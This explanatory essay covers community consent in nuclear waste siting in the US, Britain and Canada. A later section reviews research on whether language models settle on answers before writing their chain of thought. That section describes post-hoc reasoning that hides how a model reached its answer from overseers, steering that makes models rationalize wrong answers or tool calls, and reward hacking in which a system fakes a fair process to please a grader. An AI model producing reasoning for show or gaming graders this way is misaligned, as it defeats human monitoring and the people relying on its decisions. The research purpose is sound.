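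*Louisiana left out as three states advance in federal nuclear campus talks* (Mckendry, 2026) counts 28 applications from 26 states. In July the Energy Department signed memorandums of understanding with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah. *5 states advance in Energy Department’s high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the department's aim of supporting "final disposition of used nuclear fuel". An Associated Press report on KUER, *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026), says the five states agreed to accept waste from around the country in exchange for federal help and thousands of jobs.

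West Virginia joined them in September after a campaign led by Governor Patrick Morrisey, according to *WV considered to host federal nuclear campus* (Adams, 2026). The state had no operating nuclear facilities, and it banned new nuclear plants until 2022. At the press conference, Morrisey talked about competing with states with long nuclear histories.

According to McElhinny (2026), in *Administration*, the state's original 48-page proposal had a different emphasis, beginning with recycling and temporarily storing spent fuel, with reactors and manufacturing to follow. State officials had offered four sites without consulting the people who lived near them, and the plan came out through a records request. Raw Story's *Fury boils over as GOP governor offers Civil War site* (2026), drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes residents' anger on learning that the state had offered a Civil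 War battlefield near Harpers Ferry.

Morrisey now promised that West Virginia would "not be a dumping ground for nuclear waste". His administration explained the contradiction by calling the proposal a bureaucratic document and the promise the governor's word. On September 30 the state wrote to the department that it would take no further part in the program (News and Sentinel, *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus*, 2026).

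The state had not settled on a campus the way Congress settled on Yucca Mountain, since the governor gave it up within weeks. Officials might have consulted residents before signing anything binding, but they would have had to hurry. According to Exchange Monitor's *West Virginia becomes sixth state selected under DOE’s nuclear campus program*, the department expected to sign host agreements before the end of the year.

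The department describes the campuses as "voluntary federal-state partnerships" in *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*, its page on the program. This is fair for the states, since none had to apply and West Virginia left as easily as it had joined. But a state can volunteer a county that has not agreed to take part, and the arrangement would still fit the department's description.

Utah was more open than West Virginia. Its bid, *Operation Gigawatt*, has sections on engaging stakeholders and on public concerns. On March 27, Governor Spencer Cox went to Tooele County to announce that the state would compete to bring a campus there, according to KSL's *Utah one of 5 potential host states for a nuclear energy campus*. People in the county therefore knew early that it was a candidate, but the announcement came five days before the deadline, which left them little time to influence the bid.

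On December 1 the department said it would draft host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. It gave no reason for leaving out Louisiana, where three parishes had shown strong interest and the state had suggested offshore salt domes for permanent disposal. Idaho is still negotiating, according to *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus* (Mullenix, 2026).

None of these states can yet host a permanent repository, because Congress would first have to change the law that names only Yucca Mountain. A state that agrees to store spent fuel in the meantime would not know when, or whether, the fuel will leave.

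### Britain's search for a willing community

Britain did more than the United States to open its national waste policy to debate before it looked for a site. After Nirex's defeat in Cumbria, the government appointed an independent committee in 2003. The committee spent almost three years asking experts and the public what to do with the country's radioactive waste. In 2006 it recommended burying the waste deep underground, storing it safely until then, and looking for a community willing to host the repository. The government accepted the advice, and in June 2008 it invited communities to come forward.

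So a volunteer in 2008 could not choose another disposal method, but the public had already had a chance to argue about that. The committee had said, however, that its advice on burial concerned existing waste and that waste from new reactors raised separate questions. In 2007 a judge ruled that the government's consultation on new reactors had been unfair and unlawful. The government consulted again and announced its support for new reactors in January 2008, five months before it asked for volunteers. A council that agreed to take the existing waste could expect a request to take the new waste too.

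Only one area came forward. The district of Copeland, which includes the Sellafield nuclear site, expressed an interest, as did neighboring Allerdale and Cumbria County Council, which covered both districts. A partnership of local organizations studied the idea for about three years. In a 2012 poll, 68 percent of people in Copeland supported continuing the search, as did about half of people in Allerdale and in the rest of the county.

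On January 30, 2013, Copeland council's executive voted 6 to 1 to go ahead with the search and Allerdale's voted 5 to 2 in favor, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 against. The government had agreed to go ahead only if both levels of local government consented, so the search ended. County leaders worried about the area's geology and the Lake District's reputation. They also pointed out that the right of withdrawal was not yet in law, so a future government might not honor it.

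The government respected the refusal that the consent process had produced, but later changed the rules about who could refuse. Its December 2018 policy requires only one of an area's main councils to take part. Under this policy, Copeland might have been able to continue without the county.

Under the 2018 policy, anyone with an interest, including a landowner, can start talks with the developer, a public body now called Nuclear Waste Services. If the talks go well, a community partnership forms and receives up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million if the developer drills deep boreholes. Participating councils can withdraw at any time until a final test of public support, but not afterward. The test could be a referendum, a poll or a formal consultation, and the developer cannot apply for permission to build unless residents of the host community show their support.

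The test comes only after years of study, so residents who object at the start have to persuade their council to leave or wait. In Lincolnshire this took four years. In July 2021 people learned that the county council had been in talks about a former gas terminal at Theddlethorpe, a village on the coast. The county and district councils joined a partnership with the developer in 2022, despite strong local opposition. In January 2025 the developer turned from the terminal to farmland a few miles inland, which gave residents there a new reason to object. Reform UK won control of the county council in May, and the council withdrew in June.

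The delay wasn't inevitable. In the East Riding of Yorkshire, the council withdrew within a month of the developer announcing a search in January 2024. The same policy applied in both places, but residents' power under it depended on how quickly their councillors agreed with them.

Allerdale had also joined the new search, but the developer dropped it in 2023 because it had too little suitable rock. By late 2026 only Mid Copeland and South Copeland remained, both on the west Cumbrian coast near Sellafield. Neither has reached the test of public support. Eighteen years after inviting the whole country to volunteer, Britain is looking in the same area where Nirex failed. Familiarity with the nuclear industry may be the reason, as in the reactor towns of Finland and Sweden. But with no other candidate left, the developer has more reason to keep west Cumbria in the search, and residents can no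 longer assume that the repository will go elsewhere if they refuse.

### Kincardine, Ontario

The order in which a developer asks communities for consent can matter as much as whether it asks them. Kincardine, a municipality on Lake Huron, has one of the world's largest nuclear plants, and much of the low-level and intermediate-level waste from Ontario's reactors was already stored there. In the early 2000s its council approached the owner of the waste, Ontario Power Generation, about keeping it there permanently.

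The two sides signed a hosting agreement in October 2004, under which Kincardine and its neighbors would receive about C$35 million over 30 years. Early in 2005 the municipality polled its residents by telephone and found that 60 percent supported the plan and 22 percent opposed it. The company then designed a repository 680 meters down, studied its environmental effects and applied for a license. A federal review panel recommended approval in 2015.

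The site is also in the traditional territory of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which consists of two First Nations. Nobody had asked for their consent when the nuclear plant was built, and the 2004 agreement did not include them. In 2013 the company promised not to build the repository without their support. Canadian law required the government to consult them, and the promise also gave them the power to refuse.

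By then the site and design were fixed, and Ontario Power Generation had been preparing its application for years. The members of the two First Nations could reject the plan, but it was too late for them to help write it. On January 31, 2020, they voted against it by 1,058 to 170. The company kept its promise and ended the project.

Kincardine had volunteered, and most of the residents it polled agreed, so the project had consent by the usual standard, though not everyone's. If the company had gone to the Saugeen Ojibway Nation in 2004, it might have been refused 15 years sooner, or found a plan that both communities could accept. The size of the vote makes refusal the more likely outcome, but people were voting after half a century of nuclear development without their agreement, and an early approach might have mattered to them.

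### The Nuclear Waste Negotiator

The American negotiator who sought volunteers in the early 1990s also owed his job to a settled choice. Congress created the office in the same 1987 law that singled out Yucca Mountain. In principle the negotiator could also seek a host for a repository, but in practice he looked for somewhere to keep spent fuel until Yucca Mountain opened.

The first negotiator, David Leroy, a former lieutenant governor of Idaho, wrote to states, counties and every federally recognized tribe. He offered grants of $100,000 to study the idea, and larger grants to those that went further. Most of the applicants were tribes. Governors stopped interested counties but had much less power over reservations. Critics saw the offer to tribes as a way around the states' refusals, one that relied on many tribes' poverty. Leroy and some tribal leaders replied that tribes were sovereign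 governments that could judge the offer for themselves.

A tribal government could also apply without asking its members. Grace Thorpe, a member of the Sac and Fox Nation in Oklahoma, learned from a newspaper that her tribe had applied for a grant. She collected signatures for a special meeting, where almost everyone voted to withdraw, and the tribe gave the money back.

The Mescalero Apache Tribe in New Mexico went further than any other applicant. After Congress cut off the larger grants, its leaders negotiated directly with a group of electric utilities. In January 1995 members voted against the store by 490 to 362. Supporters petitioned for another vote, and in March members approved the store by 593 to 372. The talks with the utilities broke down the following year. By then the negotiator's office had closed without finding a host.

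People can change their minds in six weeks for good reasons, and turnout was higher the second time. But the project's supporters got a second chance because they lost the first vote, and opponents could not count on a third once the utilities had signed contracts and begun to build.

### What can be settled before anyone asks

In each of these cases somebody committed to part of the project before asking the people who would live near it.

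| Case | Who committed first | What was settled when others were asked | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, 2026 | State officials | Which sites to offer, and for what | The state |
| Britain since 2018 | National government | Deep burial | Councils, then residents in a final test |
| Kincardine, 2004–20 | The town and the company | The site and the design | The Saugeen Ojibway Nation |
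| Mescalero, 1994–95 | Tribal leaders | Storing utilities' spent fuel on the reservation | Tribal members |

Whether to build anything at all is usually settled first. A town that asks why the waste can't stay where it is will hear that this was already decided in national policy. That answer is more convincing in Britain, where a committee spent years considering the question in public, than it was in the American search for a temporary store, when the need for the store depended on how soon Yucca Mountain would open.

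The choice of technology tends to be settled next, because geologists have to know what kind of site to look for. A community can then usually negotiate over roads, buildings and monitoring. But if the process is designed around burial, a community that would accept surface storage but not an underground repository can express that preference only by withdrawing.

The developer or a government often decides who counts as the host community, which may be the most important choice. Different levels of government can also disagree. A newsletter from the Energy Communities Alliance, a group of local governments near federal nuclear sites, describes such a dispute over the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The state wanted the Energy Department to start looking for repositories elsewhere, and the state's environment secretary wanted the authority to stop shipments. Leaders in nearby Carlsbad,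 a town of 32,000, were furious because they regarded the plant as a good neighbor and wanted more nuclear facilities.

A consent process can also treat local officials' views as the community's before residents are consulted. In Colorado, a regional development group took tens of thousands of dollars from the federal government to find out how city and county officials felt about hosting spent fuel, according to KUNC's *Many states have resisted nuclear waste storage plans* (2025). The survey committed nobody, but officials who have spent months considering the benefits may already favor an answer by the time they hold a public meeting. The people they meet may also doubt the whole process. Rocky Mountain PBS's *Mistrust bubbles up as nuclear waste storage talks come to rural Colorado* reports that mistrust was the main theme of the responses when the department asked the public for views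 on waste storage.

Finally, the rules must set when a community loses the right to withdraw and how many chances each side gets before then. Suppose a community has a 40 percent chance of voting yes whenever it votes. If supporters can call a new vote after each defeat, and one yes is final, the chance of a yes within three votes is 1 minus 0.6 cubed, or 78 percent. Suppose a more willing community has to agree at each of five stages, with an 80 percent chance each time. The chance that it stays to the end is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. Real votes aren't independent, as these calculations assume, because people remember the last one. Still, the rules can make a reluctant community likely to host and a willing one likely to withdraw.

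### Does need make consent less real?

Some critics object to consent-based siting even where everyone has a vote. They argue that poor communities will volunteer for facilities that richer ones refuse, so seeking consent leads to the community with the fewest alternatives.

In an early example from West Virginia, newspaper publisher David Corcoran campaigned in the 1980s to bring high-level waste storage to McDowell County or neighboring Wyoming County, where the coal industry was leaving. The Los Angeles Times' *Devastated Area May Place Its Hopes in Nuclear Waste Storage* describes Corcoran telling a philosophy class that outsiders had exploited the area for more than a century. He thought a federal waste store would be the first industry not to exploit it.

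Such a campaign is hard to judge. Corcoran was not a victim of somebody else's plan, and refusing the waste on his neighbors' behalf would have taken away their choice without giving them jobs. But a county that is losing its only industry may accept risks that it would refuse if it had other options. A higher payment doesn't solve this problem, because the payment is what makes the offer hard to refuse. Funding independent advice helps more, as does paying a community to study the project whether or not it later agrees.

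Volunteer communities may also have unsuitable geology, as Gyeongju did. Cumbria County Council's leaders made this part of their case in 2013, arguing that the government should look for the safest place instead of the easiest. However, Nuclear Waste Services ruled out Allerdale on geological grounds, so relying on a willing community doesn't have to mean lax technical testing.

### What defenders say

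Supporters of these programs have a good answer to the complaint that national policy comes first. The waste already exists, and most of it is in stores not designed to last thousands of years. A country has to decide what to do about it, and one town cannot make that decision for everyone. If every volunteer community could reopen energy policy, no search would get as far as studying a site's geology. On this view, a local vote should cover local matters, and opponents of nuclear power can vote on it in national elections.

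They can also say that the early steps are harmless because they bind nobody. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) notes that the American memorandums were not firm commitments by either the states or the federal government. Somebody has to make the first inquiry, and a mayor who had to hold a referendum first would probably never make it. Sending a bid to learn what the government is offering in return for taking waste is very different from agreeing to accept it.

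The defenders' best evidence is how these cases ended. West Virginia, Cumbria in 2013, Lincolnshire and the Saugeen Ojibway Nation all said no, and each refusal ended plans for the project there, as in northern Sweden, even where the process had started badly.

That argument is weaker in West Virginia than in Ontario. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation's members stopped the repository by voting against it. West Virginians had no vote and relied on a records request and a governor who decided that the campus was not worth the trouble. Residents of a state with a more determined governor, or without the documents, might have learned of the sites only when the host agreement was ready to sign. The department and the three remaining states have not completed their agreements, so they could still give the county concerned a vote and let it withdraw until a set date.

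## Do AI models settle on an answer before they reason?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is post-hoc if it justifies an answer that was fixed before the steps appeared, although readers naturally assume that the steps produced the answer. A hearing held to defend a chosen site likewise comes after the decision.

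Whether a model reasons before or after settling on an answer matters because people use its reasoning steps to supervise it. A doctor might read them to check a suggested diagnosis, and a safety team might search them for flawed logic or harmful plans. If the model had already settled on its answer, every step can look sensible without showing how the model reached it.

Residents at a hearing have to judge from an official's conduct whether the choice is still open, but researchers studying a language model have better tools. They can run the same question hundreds of times, and they can delete some of the model's reasoning steps or replace them with wrong ones. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also measure what happens inside it.

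Two studies from 2023 started much of this work. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. Sometimes the final answer stayed the same, and some larger models answered without relying on their written steps.

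### Reading the answer in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model before it had written anything. They tested five small models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, all trained to follow instructions but not specially trained in long reasoning. The yes-or-no questions came from four tasks: spotting anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and solving short logic puzzles.

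Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the model has processed the question but has not started its reasoning. Its internal activity at that point is a long list of numbers called activations. For each task, Cox and colleagues took 500 questions and averaged the activations separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average to get a direction pointing from "no" to "yes". Their linear probe, a very simple classifier, measures how closely the activations for a new question line up with that direction.

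They tested the probe on another 500 questions per task and scored it by AUC. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random question the model will answer "yes" to above a random one it will answer "no" to. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Average accuracy gained by writing steps | Answers changed when dots replaced the steps | Answers changed when wrong steps replaced them |
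|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | None | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. On the first two tasks the probe was almost perfect, and the written steps added little or nothing to accuracy. The probe did worst on the logic puzzles, probably because the models worked out many of those answers while writing. The sport results fit this explanation less well, because the steps helped about as much there as on the puzzles, yet the probe still did fairly well.

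The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers for each pairing of model and task. At least 80 percent of answers stayed the same in 18 of the 20 pairings when the reasoning was replaced by dots.

### Altering the activity inside

A probe could detect a pattern that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test for this, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of the yes-minus-no direction to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it toward the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed activations in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

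Pushing along the probe's direction changed answers more effectively than random pushes did, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. The random pushes also changed some answers, but their success rate generally leveled off around 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

In one case, the model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Most of the steered reasoning was less coherent than this apparent rationalization. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify a random sample of 200 responses. It found that 47 invented facts to support the new answer, 40 stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 contained false statements and a conclusion that did not follow even from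 those. Stronger steering produced more of this incoherent reasoning.

The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have worked partly by making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by stopping the push before the answer.

Cox and colleagues got a much weaker result from GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model trained by trial and error to work through problems in writing before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. The researchers think reasoning models may form their answers mostly during the chain of thought, though their steering method may not suit this model.

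### Can a predictable answer still change?

A probe can show that a model's answer is predictable before the model reasons, but showing that the answer is fixed requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. Similarly, someone who has lunch with the same colleague every week may be able to predict the colleague's order before the menu arrives, even though the colleague would order something else if the fish had run out.

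On anachronisms, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and removing the reasoning changed few of them. But the answers were often not fixed, because misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. They were less settled than the choice of Yucca Mountain, which no comment at a hearing could have changed. They usually stayed the same because the model's own reasoning contained nothing that would change them.

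*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in arithmetic. Probes could detect information about carried digits from the prompt. But when the researchers asked the model for its answer at successive points in the working, the answer usually became reliably correct only near the end.

A probe can also detect a word the model is about to write, which researchers may mistake for its final choice. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong answer. A probe identified the answer it was about to name 96.6 percent of the time. A probe trained to find the final answer succeeded only 22.1 percent of the time, little better than the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

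Han and colleagues ran a second experiment with a different model, different questions and a different probe, and this time the final answer was easier to read than the next answer mentioned. They could not tell which of these changes reversed the result. Their warning probably applies less to the probe Cox and colleagues used before the reasoning began than to probes used partway through it.

### What happens in larger reasoning models?

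In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their unfinished reasoning. They did this in three ways: with a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by having another model read the text so far.

On MMLU, multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the interruptions did well from the start, while the model reading the text could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so the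 text reader still lagged somewhat behind the probe on hard questions.

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe's reading at first indicated an answer that was right for an older version. At step 38 the reasoning turned to the newer version, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to the correct answer.

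In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model's answer stops changing. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer, leaving out questions it could answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In Google's gemma-4-26B the jump often came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The models then kept writing, often questioning or rechecking the answer, but this had little effect on it.

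The reasoning before the jump did affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's work on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the jump and cut off everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they kept the full text and changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent. The later text still had some influence, because changing half of its numbers lowered that rate to 72 percent.

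On these questions, the model reached an answer partway through its reasoning rather than starting with one and defending it. The rechecking that followed was more like a hearing held after a decision, because the doubts the model expressed rarely changed the answer.

Outsiders cannot measure the activations of closed commercial models, but they can edit the models' written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counting how often the answer changed. The table gives some of the results for judging whether film reviews were positive and for solving school mathematics problems.

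| Model | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot) | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 8.8% |

If removing a sentence from a model's reasoning rarely changes its answer, that is weak evidence that the model had the answer in advance, because the remaining sentences may contain enough to recover it. This caution applies to GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty call decorative. Removing a sentence from Kimi-K2.5's mathematical reasoning, for example, almost never changed the answer, yet the model got 96 percent of the problems right with written steps and only 2 percent without them. It needed the reasoning, even though it rarely needed any particular sentence. The results for o4-mini, whose answers changed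 often, are more informative, since an answer that changes when a sentence is removed was not fixed beforehand.

### When does an early answer do harm?

An early answer to an easy question is usually harmless. A model that can recall a capital city does not need to derive it, and a correct explanation written afterward may still help the reader. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, it used 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its accuracy, so most of the reasoning had added time and expense without changing the result.

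Cox and colleagues also point out that post-hoc reasoning can be useful. If a model has good reason to be confident in its first answer but makes a mistake while writing, returning to that answer may be better than following the mistake to a wrong conclusion.

Some problems are too hard for a model to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used three such tasks, including date calculations and finding the largest connected area in a grid. The small model Qwen3-4B got 15 to 18 percent right without written steps and at least 92 percent with them. Liu and colleagues chose the tasks for this difference, so the figures don't show how common such problems are.

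The danger is greatest when a model starts with a confident wrong answer. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) compared this with the human tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimated each model's initial belief from the probability it gave each multiple-choice option before reasoning.

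On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B's reasoning was shorter when the model initially favored one option strongly. The reasoning explained that option more, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others, and was more likely to end up supporting the initial choice. If that choice was wrong, the reasoning seldom corrected it. Writing out its reasoning slightly lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions, from 71.1 to 69.0 percent, but raised it from 21.7 to 34.3 percent on algebra word problems. Most of this evidence is correlational, and questions that make a model confident may differ in other ways that also affect its reasoning.

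Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. When allowed to reason at length, it still recommended walking in 85 to 100 percent of the sampled runs, depending on the instructions.

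In one run the model wrote about walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but didn't settle the point. A reader could easily mistake this for careful reasoning. However, nine of the ten correct recommendations came when the model reasoned at length, so the written steps sometimes did correct the mistake. The study covers one question and one small model, so it cannot show how often other models fail this way.

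### How reliable are the tests?

To test a detector of post-hoc reasoning, researchers need a model they know reasons that way. Liu and colleagues made one by training Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to write out its full reasoning even though each prompt contained the correct answer. They used 5,000 examples for each task.

Their detector, called Necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer with its reasoning, *p*, and without it, *q*:

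Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

A score near 1 means the answer depends heavily on the reasoning, and a score near 0 means the model would probably have given the same answer without it. In a hypothetical case where removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 90 percent to 10 percent, the score is 0.91. If the probability stays at 90 percent, the score is 0.

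The detector worked, with the post-hoc model's scores falling further below the original model's as training went on. But this was an easy case, because the correct answer was still in the prompt when Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning. Detecting a model that forms its own early answer could be harder. Removing the reasoning may also put a model in a situation that never came up in training, which can change its answer for reasons unrelated to how it normally reaches one.

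Results also depend on what a test removes. In *ICE* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating explanations, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.13 for necessity on mathematics problems when the test removed individual tokens, but 0.80 when it removed whole steps. Someone who used only the first test would conclude that the model hardly needed its reasoning.

Jo had similar trouble with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As a check, Jo gave it activations from the moment Qwen3-8B was writing its recommendation to walk. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive".

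With the second wording, the oracle's output just before the recommendation was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended with the correct advice to drive. The sample is small, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B can lean toward one answer and still give the other.

### Acting first and hearing objections

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools, for example to search a database or send a message. An early choice may matter more for an agent, because its actions can be harder to undo than a written answer.

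In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models have already decided whether to call a tool when they start reasoning. On two sets of requests, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time, so some choices probably changed during the reasoning.

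Steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and the requests. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool did not fit the request, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that models often justified the new action this way in their written reasoning instead of resisting it.

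Other models decide while reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that must decide whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 possible from the text alone. After the reasoning, its AUC was 0.98. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the probe could predict the decision almost perfectly at once. The timing evidently depends on how people train and use a model.

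Developers can also have models consult each other, with each reading the others' arguments before giving a final answer. Wan and colleagues tested something close to one turn of such a debate. They gave one model's reasoning to a second model, using cases where the reasoning supported a different answer from the second model's first choice and contained enough information to reach that answer.

Models often switched to another model's answer when given its argument, but less often when their initial preference was strong. On commonsense questions, models with a strong preference switched about half the time, and those with a weak preference switched 78 to 83 percent of the time. On questions about social situations, the rates were 38 to 42 percent for strong preferences and 57 to 70 percent for weak ones. Keeping the initial answer was not always a mistake, since the other model could be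 wrong.

These experiments are only weak evidence about consultation by AI agents. No agent in them acted and then asked a person for approval, so they cannot show whether an agent would reverse its action if the person refused. The experiments also did not have several models argue over many rounds. To learn whether such a debate changed anything, researchers would have to record each model's answer before the first exchange. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the models had persuaded each other or had agreed from the beginning.

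## What do the siting cases teach about training AI to follow a fair process?

A procedural target is the goal of training an AI system to follow a fair process, rather than to reach outcomes listed as right. Suppose a city wants a system to recommend a site for a bus depot. The developer can't train it on a list of correct sites, because residents disagree about how much noise a better bus service is worth. They might still agree that the system should find out whom the depot would affect, ask those people for their views, compare several sites and explain its choice.

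*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) uses the term "procedural pluralism" for a broader version of this idea, in which people share authority over how to frame a problem, what counts as evidence, how to combine their views and how to appeal. Drawing on research into due process, the paper lists voice, reasons, a way to contest decisions and audit trails as requirements for a legitimate algorithm.

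A siting developer can provide most of that list even when it will not change its choice. The hearings on Yucca Mountain gave Nevadans a chance to speak, reasons and a written record, but only after Congress had ruled out every other site. When the law required developers to discuss alternatives, they had reason to list poor ones.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure of a goal without achieving the goal. When a model learns to do this in training, AI researchers often call it reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as behavior that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way.

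### A grader that counts steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In an invented example, the grader reads the depot system's report and gives one point each for naming the affected parties, asking for their views, listing options and giving reasons.

One system reads the residents' replies and then chooses a site. Another chooses a site at the start, goes through the same four steps and writes a report defending its choice. Both score 4. But considering the replies takes time, and revising a plan late may introduce mistakes. If the first system loses 0.3 points on speed and accuracy as a result, its score falls to 3.7, and training favors the system that decided first.

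The training in this example rewards pretense, though nobody intended it to. The grader can't distinguish the two reports, and it applies a small penalty for listening.

### Reversing a decisive objection

The developer can test whether the system takes objections into account by changing what people tell it. In one version of a case, a resident writes that buses leaving the depot would block the only exit from an ambulance station. In an otherwise identical version, the resident writes that the ambulances have a second exit on another street. A system that weighs the objection should reject the site in the first version and keep it in the second.

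Suppose the developer writes ten such pairs and gives 0.4 points for each one in which the decision changes as it should, for a maximum of 4. The first system changes its decision in eight pairs, which adds 3.2 points and raises its total to 6.9. The second never changes its decision and stays at 4, so training now favors listening by a wide margin.

It would favor giving in to everyone even more. A system that drops any site as soon as somebody objects strongly would pass all ten pairs and total 7.7. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which the difference between the two versions should not change the decision. The same complaint might be worded politely in one version and angrily in the other, or attributed to a famous resident in one and an unknown resident in the other. Suppose there are ten of these pairs, a system loses 0.4 points each time its decision changes between versions,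 and the system that listens makes this mistake once.

| System | Four steps | Cost of listening | Decisive objections | Irrelevant changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides after listening | 4 | −0.3 | +3.2 | −0.4 | 6.5 |
| Decides first | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Yields to everyone | 4 | −0.3 | +4.0 | −4.0 | 3.7 |

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which complicates the scoring. If a system ignores the objection but has a 70 percent chance of picking the site on each run, its answers will differ in 42 percent of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The developer therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often the system picks the site.

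Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, used pairs of the second kind to measure whether a small language model yields to its user. They gave it 512 arithmetic questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. The hint had influenced the model if it picked a wrong answer more often when the hint suggested that answer than when it suggested the other one. Because both versions contain a wrong hint, the comparison separates following the hint from bad arithmetic.

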